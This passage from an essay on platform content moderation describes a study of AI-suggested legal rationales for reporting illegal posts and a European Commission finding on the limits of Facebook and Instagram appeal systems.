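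Language models could write more specific statements, but a fluent reason can still be wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a related task by asking 450 people to report illegal posts and explain which German law each post broke. Some had no help, some saw one suggested law with a short rationale, and others saw arguments for and against several laws.

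The single suggestion made people faster when it was correct. But it didn't improve the reasons they wrote, and in some cases their reasons were worse than those of people who had no help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law more often than those who saw one suggestion. The participants were reporting posts, not explaining removals, so the results may not carry over to moderators. Still, a platform could try showing its staff the best arguments for and against a removal. For the post about the landlord, the argument against removal would be that the user was condemning the insult.

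A specific statement is of limited use if the user can't respond to it. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that the appeal systems on Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users explain their case or provide evidence. With a system like that, the user could ask for another review but couldn't point out that "parasites" was the landlord's word.
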